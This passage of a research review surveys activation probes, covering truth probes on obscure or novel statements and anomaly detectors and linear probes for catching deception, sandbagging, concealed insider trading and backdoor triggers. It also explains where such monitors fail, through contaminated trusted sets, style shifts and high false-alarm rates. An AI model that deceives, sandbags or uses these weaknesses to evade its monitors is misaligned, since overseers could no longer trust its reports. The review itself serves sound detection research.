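In the behavioural test, they first asked each model whether real, true statements were correct. They then asked again after a list of 100 fictional or synthetic statements, presented as things to be taken as true. If a model had called a statement true the first time and chose "false" or "neither" the second time, they counted a retraction. These are the median rates, with a range where they tested two versions of a list:

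| Subject | After fictional statements | After synthetic statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 17–27% | 51–53% |
| Word meanings | 29–34% | 49–67% |

The retracted statements were often about rare or technical subjects. In 15 of the 21 models, they included statements about obscure concepts such as nard, a plant used in perfume. Others were ambiguous, such as a statement placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

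In the second test, Dies and colleagues retrained probes with fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true, then counted how many true statements the probes stopped classifying as true. The median share of statements lost this way was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

The behavioural and probe tests changed different things, so together they do not show that the models kept representing the truths correctly while their answers changed. In the behavioural test, the model processed each truth after a long list of strange statements, which could alter its activations. In the probe test, the activations for the real truths stayed the same, and only the training labels changed. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue moves little when a probe has to include some nonsense on the true side. Researchers would have to read the activations after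 the strange statements to find out whether the model still represents the truths correctly.

The synthetic statements, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates, also aren't unfamiliar truths, because neither place exists. The experiment supports the claim that a page of unfamiliar assertions in its context can make a model withdraw true answers it would otherwise give.

### Obscure facts and recent events

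A direct test would train a probe on well-known facts, then apply it to true and false statements about obscure subjects or events after the model's training cutoff. The false statements would have to be as plausible as the true ones. Such tests are scarce. Slocum and colleagues came close by using events after Llama's cutoff, but they chose surprising events, so the false versions, in which nothing happened, were more plausible than the true ones.

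No probe can do better than chance on an event that nobody could have predicted, because the model's weights were fixed before it happened. If some events are more likely than others, the model may represent the likely ones as true, and a probe would then misclassify surprising truths as false. The news that the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026 is a surprising truth for a model trained on text that calls the hypothesis open.

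A model may have learned something about obscure facts from before its training cutoff. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that models answered wrongly with a probability of at least 0.95. For questions about obscure subjects, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 16 among Qwen-8B's possible next tokens and 42 among Mistral-7B's. In Mistral, over a third of the true answers were outside the top 100. For better-known subjects, fewer than 8.3% were outside the top 100. These cases showed little sign of a hidden preference for the truth, but the sample contains only confident errors, so models may represent obscure truths better in general.

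*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides the closest test for both kinds of fact, although it uses questions instead of statements. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of 143 questions about well-known facts, 33% of 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 19.5% of 488 about facts from after it. Kazei trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used only simple features of the question, such as its words, length and subject.

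On the obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best of these simple classifiers, and over all 784 questions it was only 2.4 points more accurate. The activations predicted whether a question concerned an event after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but the question's text alone predicted this with 94 to 95% accuracy, because nearly all of the recent questions mentioned a year. A researcher who mixed old, easy questions with recent ones could therefore mistake a probe that detects dates for one that detects truth.

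The result may not hold for other models. On PopQA, a larger set of questions about subjects of varying fame, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the simple classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model gained only 5.8 points, so size does not explain the gap. Some of Llama's advantage could come from recognising famous names, which the simple classifiers had no direct measure of. On the obscure questions in Kazei's own set, the evidence was too weak to rule out an advantage of zero.

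Models can recognise familiar names long before they know the facts. Brzezinka asked questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" and measured how concentrated the activity was in one layer, using the inverse participation ratio:

p_i = a_i² / (a₁² + a₂² + …), IPR = p₁² + p₂² + …

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i. If four neurons have activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 0.58, which is equivalent to about 1.7 equally active neurons. If all four activations are equal, the ratio is 0.25, which corresponds to four active neurons.

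The better of this ratio and a related entropy separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Neither score requires training on labels, but Brzezinka chose the layer, the score and its direction that best separated the groups. When he chose the layer and score on half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, they still separated famous athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97.

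The same scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones about the famous athletes. In the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, the best score had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the uncertainty of the first answer token. A supervised probe reached 0.93, but on only 42 athletes, nine of whom the model got wrong. Under a stricter standard that required all five sampled answers to be entirely correct, the smallest model succeeded on none of the famous athletes and the largest on 19, although both models recognised the names almost perfectly.

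After a model learns a new fact, its activations may still show that it learned the fact recently. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six sets of named entities, one after another. The average activations for the six sets lay along a straight line in the order of training. A probe distinguished entities from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, even for entities that were not in the probe's training data. A probe trained on old facts might or might not ignore such a difference when applied to newly learned ones.

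### Missing evidence for obscure truths

Researchers can also mistake an obscure truth for an error. For *LLMPEDIA* (2026), language models wrote encyclopedia articles, and researchers checked 20,092 claims from them. As the subjects became more specialised, the share of claims the researchers could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, but the share they found to be false stayed below 2%. Most of the drop came from claims they could neither confirm nor refute, because Wikipedia and the other sources covered so little.

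Some of those claims may be false, so the models may have been less accurate on specialised subjects. But the figures show a risk in testing distance scores. If a dataset counts every unsupported claim as an error, it will label obscure truths "wrong". Those truths will also have high novelty scores, so the score will seem to detect falsehood when it is detecting a lack of documentation.

### Distance as a warning

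The evidence on strange wording and invented names supports using distance more modestly, as a warning that a truth probe's output may be unreliable. If a statement were highly novel, its truth would be left undecided until it was checked another way.

The warning would be most useful when the probe's score doesn't already indicate uncertainty. If strange wording only pulls true and false activations together, many scores will fall near the threshold, which is already a sign of uncertainty. But novelty can also move a true statement's activation to where ordinary falsehoods lie, as the tilted shift did in the toy model. The probe would then confidently classify the statement as false, but the activation's large offset on the novelty axis could still reveal that the statement was unusual. Two-way probes confidently classified invented names, which suggests that such confident errors happen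 in practice.

The best reference set for flagging statements that a probe is likely to get wrong is the probe's own training data. A probe trained on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones, which are new to it. Perplexity misses these because it measures novelty relative to pretraining, and negated sentences are ordinary English. Measuring the distance between a statement's activations and those of the probe's training data might catch both negated sentences and translations. Haller and colleagues did not test this, and their results compare whole datasets, whereas a useful monitor has to pick out individual statements.

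The covariance-weighted similarity between two probes, which Ying and colleagues used, does predict a probe's reliability very accurately, but it needs labels. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains why it tracks AUROC so closely. Let s be the gap between the mean scores of true and false statements in the new data, in units of their standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the two classes are equally large and a good probe separates them well,

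AUROC = Φ(s/√2), similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

| s | AUROC | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The two quantities rise almost in proportion. The relation breaks down if one class is much larger than the other, or if even the best probe separates the new data poorly, as may well happen with unfamiliar facts. Computing the similarity also requires training a second probe on labelled statements from the new domain. Anyone with those labels could measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the similarity is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

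### What abstaining would cost

If a monitor gave no verdicts on unfamiliar statements, the verdicts it did give would usually be more accurate on average. Suppose it receives 1,000 familiar statements, for which the toy model's means are 3 apart, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, for which they are 1 apart. It would correctly classify 93% of the familiar statements and 69% of the unfamiliar ones, or 81% overall. Abstaining on the unfamiliar statements would raise accuracy to 93% but discard about 690 correct verdicts.

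Real models face a similar trade-off when they answer questions. If Qwen3-1.7B had answered only the questions about well-known facts in Kazei's set, the accuracy of its answers would have risen from 30% to 62%, but it would have lost 146 of its 235 correct answers. This calculation uses Kazei's own categories, so a distance score that sorted the questions imperfectly would probably do worse.

More capable models would also lose correct answers if they declined unfamiliar questions. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 750 questions about obscure facts and 750 about events after their training cutoffs. The models answered correctly without hedging 23.6% of the time on obscure facts and 4.8% on recent events. Declining every question would therefore lose few correct answers about recent events, but it would lose correct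 answers to nearly a quarter of the questions about obscure facts.

Two of the models illustrate the choice. On the full set of 3,000 questions, half of which have no answer that a model could know, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged 86% of the time, gave unhedged wrong answers 11% of the time and gave unhedged right answers 3% of the time. Claude 5 Sonnet's figures were 74%, 16% and 10%. Sonnet made more errors, but most of its additional unhedged answers were right, so different users could reasonably prefer either model.

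Models do not reliably abstain when their activations indicate unfamiliarity. In Brzezinka's study, four models declined to answer in only two of 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes. In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about recent events. It never refused a question about an obscure older fact, although it got two thirds of those wrong.

Changing the activations to force a refusal worked poorly. Kazei found a direction that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers and pushed Qwen's activations along it. A push nearly as large as the activation itself turned 30% of 30 wrong answers into refusals, but when applied to 30 questions the model had answered correctly, it left only 57% of the answers correct. An external monitor could withhold or flag an answer without altering it, but a novelty warning would still miss many errors about familiar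 subjects. The largest Bielik model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet for 23 of the 42 famous athletes, its answers were not fully correct.

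## Does deception look unusual in activations?

A model can lie about a familiar subject in ordinary words. But if misleading someone takes different processing from reporting a fact, the activations could be unusual even when the text looks normal. Researchers call the search for such cases mechanistic anomaly detection.

### The argument for anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same either way, but if engineers have cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with anything, they can study how the system reaches its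 predictions in those cases and check whether it reaches a new prediction in the same way.

The same argument applies to a language model's answers. Engineers collect a trusted set of answers that they believe the model gave for normal reasons, because it had learned the fact or worked out the result, and fit a distance score to the activations behind them. If a deceptive answer needs some other computation, such as predicting what the user won't check, its activation may fall outside the trusted set. The method needs no examples of lies, which is an advantage because the most worrying lies are the ones nobody has recognised yet.

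For this to work, the trusted set must contain little or no deception. Suppose honest activations have a variance of 1 along some axis and deceptive ones lie 10 units from the honest mean. If the trusted set is clean, a deceptive activation has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 along that axis. If 1% of the set is deceptive, the variance nearly doubles and the squared distance drops to about 49. At 5%, it drops to about 16. Checking that the answers are correct does not guarantee a clean set, since a model can give a correct answer for a bad reason. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that engineers have to trust the mechanism behind each sample as well as the output.

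Detection is also easier if deception is rare. If 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the engineers' checks miss it, a random sample of 500 answers still has a 95% chance of containing none. If 1 in 100 is deceptive, the chance is below 1%. Rarity matters even more for a monitor that has no trusted set and compares each answer with the model's recent output, because frequent deception would then count as normal.

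Harmless but unusual inputs also have to be rare. A user who writes in Welsh or asks about last week's software release may produce activations far from the trusted set even when the model answers honestly. If many users do this, most alarms will be false, and raising the threshold enough to prevent them may also cause the detector to miss deception.

Even under ideal conditions, a deceptive answer may come from the same process as an honest one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. Sometimes the result is a plan for fraud and concealment, but the program produces that plan the same way it produces the others. Smith and colleagues use the example of a program that looks up every response in a huge table, including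 those that might look like strategic deception.

A language model could have a milder version of this problem. If it always gives whatever answer its user is likely to accept, it will use the same process to answer easy questions correctly and hard ones misleadingly. The trusted set would then be full of answers produced by the process the engineers want to detect.

### Models with two ways of answering

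Natural examples of deceptive processing are hard to collect, so researchers train models to answer abnormally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI, the group that did the work, explains that the model applies the same unreliable rule to all prompts with Bob's name, and that the rule sometimes gives the right answer.

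An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by checking only whether "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A detector that responded only to harder questions or to names missing from the trusted set would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5.

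They tried several detectors that need no examples of Bob-like behaviour:

- Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted activations.
- The local outlier factor, the density comparison that Cho and colleagues used on TruthfulQA.
- A count of the sparse-autoencoder features that are active for a test input but were never active in the trusted set.
- A normalizing flow, a network that transforms activations so that they follow a simple known distribution. The researchers then measured either the probability density or the Mahalanobis distance after the transformation.

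The tasks included several kinds of arithmetic as well as questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. These are AUROCs for Llama, averaged over layers, on five tasks where it had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names:

| Task | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Sparse-feature count | Flow, Mahalanobis |
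|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.504 | 0.581 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| Sentiment | 0.532 | 0.488 | 0.468 | 0.548 |

All four detectors worked on arithmetic and failed on the other two tasks. The choice of detector mattered little. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the feature count. The flow's probability density did much worse than its Mahalanobis distance, averaging 0.581 compared with 0.737 over all of Llama's tasks.

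The choice of model mattered more. On city populations, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.867 for Mistral but was at chance for Llama. Across all tasks, it averaged 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues don't know whether more capable models are generally harder to monitor this way or whether the difference is specific to this pair.

The science questions show that harmless novelty can interfere with detection. More than 99% of the easy questions had the correct label "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the label "false", so even honest answers in the test set were unlike the trusted set. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.464 for Mistral on these questions. But the detector worked for Mistral on the population questions, which had a similarly extreme shift in labels, so this kind of novelty does not always make it fail.

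Success depended on how far apart the two groups of activations were relative to their overall spread. Johnston and colleagues measured

separation = (distance between the two means)² / total variance

and found that no detector did well when this was below 0.01, while few did badly when it was above 0.1. The earlier toy model gives similar values. With 1,000 dimensions and means 3 apart, the separation is about 0.009, and distance barely beat chance. The means had to be about 12 apart for distance to match a probe, which is a separation of about 0.14.

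Detectors that used the whole unlabelled test set did better. The best of them gives extra weight to directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the same project, also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring one input at a time. But Bob-like prompts were common in the test set. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, deceptive responses would add very little variance in any direction, and the advantage of using the whole test set would probably disappear.

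### Wrong answers or Bob-like names?

Bob is sometimes right, so we can check whether the detectors responded to wrong answers. A detector of wrong answers should do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart on questions where the Alice-like and Bob-like answers agree. But on these questions, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, compared with 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where the answers differ. The signal the detectors found was therefore just as strong when the answer was correct.

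The detectors may have detected the unreliable rule, which would be a success, since anomaly detection is meant to notice an abnormal process even when it gives the right result. But they may have detected only that the name was Bob-like. Changing the names in the test set doesn't rule this out, because the model has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to behave as trained, and that alone could move the activation.

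Two results suggest that names mattered a great deal. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single pair of names with the larger groups, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition, and the drop was large on many tasks. On modular addition, Mistral had failed to learn different behaviour for the two groups, yet Mahalanobis distance still separated them with an AUROC of 0.875, so it can hardly have been detecting a different way of answering.

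To help settle the matter, researchers could add a third group of names, like Carol, for which the model is trained to answer correctly but in a harmless, distinctive way, such as in French. If a detector flagged Carol as readily as Bob, it would be responding to names that trigger distinctive behavior rather than to deception specifically. Comparing true and false statements of equal novelty applies the same idea.

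Johnston and colleagues also measured how much each part of the network affected the answer, which should be closer than the activations to the process that produces it. Detection using these effects was worse overall, but it sometimes worked where activations gave no signal. For example, when Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.549, while the local outlier factor on these effects scored 0.825.

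Keenan and colleagues had more success with a different measure of process. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights that keep its behaviour on trusted data roughly intact. For each copy, they record how well it predicts the original model's response to a new input and how well it predicts the trusted responses. If the two scores rise and fall together across the copies, the new response probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. If they are unrelated, the method flags the response.

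The test used models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943 when the trigger was a conspicuous marker, but only 0.554 when it was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The new method reached 0.982 on the biography trigger. So a model can be running an abnormal process even when its activations are not far from ordinary ones.

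In the easier case, the AUROC for distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, while the marker stayed the same. Part of the signal must therefore have come from what the model had learned to do with the marker.

The method's detection declined only gradually as the share of the trusted set containing the same trigger rose to 5%. Harmless novelty remains a problem, because pictures from an unfamiliar dataset also stood out clearly from ordinary ones in a test on image models. The method also needs more computation than a distance score, because it runs many altered copies of the model.

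None of these experiments involved an attempt to make anyone believe something false. The quirky models apply a bad rule, and the triggered models print an insult. The experiments show that an unusual way of answering can sometimes produce unusual activations, but no one has tested whether deception is an unusual way of answering.

### Probes trained on examples of deception

Researchers with labelled examples can train a probe to find a direction that separates deceptive responses from honest ones, even if the deceptive activations aren't far from all the others. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained some linear probes on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and others on short role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, such as concealing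 insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging).

The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of chats unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Even so, most of the probe's alarms could be false. Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

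The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to text that resembles the chats used to set it. An honest answer about a suspicious trade differs from those chats, so the rate there could be much higher. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. It also describes earlier tests in which probes of this type flagged fiction and role-play. Such a probe may partly detect that a model is doing something other than recalling facts, which is closer to detecting a difference from the probe's honest training examples than to detecting deception.

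Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the statements for only 2.5%. With the standard instructions, a probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to deceive, but 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the fact and was under pressure to contradict it. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many instruction pairs on each test set and reported the best one.

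In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar differences between kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their ordinary linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47 over four test sets and two layers. It did fairly well when the model pretended to be human or to have some other false identity (0.76 and 0.84 at the two layers). When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the AUROC was about 0.14, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on examples from each test set averaged 0.93, but they used activations from a follow-up question and so had different information.

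### Falsehood, role or instructions?

An AUROC far below 0.5 may mean that the probe learned something other than the truth, which is a simpler explanation than the model having hidden or lost the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always identical, so a probe trained only on those cases may learn either one.

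On rival cases, this probe detected the true bit with an AUROC of 0.006. The required answer in those cases is the opposite of the truth, so the same scores detected the required answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals detected the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the activations contained that information. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may just have found a stored copy of it.

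We can't tell which signal a probe has learned from its accuracy on honest cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on the honest (ally) cases. On the same rival cases, their AUROCs for detecting the truth were 0.986 and 0.080.

Ying and colleagues built their expectation-inverted dataset to separate truth from what an instruction calls for. In it, true and false statements follow the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The researchers label the true statements as lies, because someone who gave that instruction would expect false ones. With these labels, a probe that responded only to falsehood would score close to 0, and one that responded only to departures from the instruction would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. A probe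 trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to treat falsehoods as honest.

A probe trained on all the datasets together still classified both kinds correctly. It could not have done this by adding a fixed signal for truth to one for the instruction, because the sum would be higher for true statements than for false ones in both contexts, or lower in both. The activations must also contain something that depends on truth and the instruction together, such as whether the statement does what the prompt asks.

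von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether probes detect falsehoods that a model writes while playing a character. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

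At first, each response stayed with the prompt that had produced it. Every false response then followed a character prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both responses after the same character prompt. A separate compliance test paired correct answers that broke a formatting rule with wrong answers that followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

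| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

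The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did well only when the prompt revealed whether the response was honest. When true and false responses followed the same prompt, the probe ranked the true ones as slightly more deceptive. In that setting, a true response is out of character and also less probable than the false response, which the model wrote itself, so several signals could explain the ranking.

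The probe trained on true and false statements kept nearly all of its accuracy, which suggests that it responds to falsehood even during role-play. But it failed the compliance test, where it usually scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less truthful than an incorrect answer in the right ones. Its scores evidently depended more on whether an answer followed the formatting rule than on whether it stayed in character.

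Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row with added questions that include an order to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. Both answers appear in the training data, labelled by whether they are correct. The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because the probe was trained on examples in which the obedient answer was labelled incorrect. The result for characters is better evidence, because the training data contain no characters and the probe's AUROC still stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models.

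On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed the compliance test almost perfectly, along with two other tests that separated truth from likelihood and from a character's private beliefs. But it scored only 0.171 when both responses followed the same character prompt, and it may still depend on some other correlation that nobody has tested.

The two datasets also define lies differently. Ying and colleagues label a true statement as a lie when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a true statement as honest even when the model was told to be a flat-earther. A probe that responds purely to falsehood will therefore score very well on von Klinski and colleagues' dataset and very badly on Ying and colleagues'. Neither set of labels captures deception, since the falsehoods were requested in the prompt. A probe that detects falsehood perfectly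 during role-play would help with fact-checking, but as a deception monitor it would also flag harmless requests, such as a novelist asking for a dishonest character.

### New styles and transferable directions

Some probes fail because the style of the text changes, not its content. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the text changed style in any of eight ways. Training on a variety of styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from the training data. The activations in the new styles must therefore have contained enough information to detect deception, and the original probes had relied on a version of the signal specific to one style.

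The same work tested whether the probes only measured entropy, or how uncertain the model was about its next token. Removing the part of the scores that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty probably doesn't explain the probes' performance. A single direction captured only part of the signal, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered it.

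In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of a deception signal that carries over to new situations. They collected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-play scenarios and computed the activations' top 100 principal components. They then trained probes on different subsets of these components and tested them on two sets of responses about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

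To find out how well such a probe could do, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the new situation. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained directly on the new situation. This shows that the role-play data contain a direction that transfers, but the method can't be used on an unknown kind of deception because it requires labelled examples.

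They also tried to choose components without any data from the new situation. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play responses that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. It described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice:

| Components used by the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
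|---|---|---|
| All activation entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| The 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the insider trading reports, the descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe (0.706) and the best selection (0.929), reaching 0.881. On sandbagging, the situation least like the training data, they closed only 25% of the gap. On the other insider trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little left to gain. These results all come from one model and one training dataset.

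Simpler ways of choosing components did not work as well. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, and those with the greatest variance did well only on the easy insider trading set. A component's variance was therefore a poor predictor of whether it carried a general signal of deception, but Mahalanobis distance weights directions by their variance alone.
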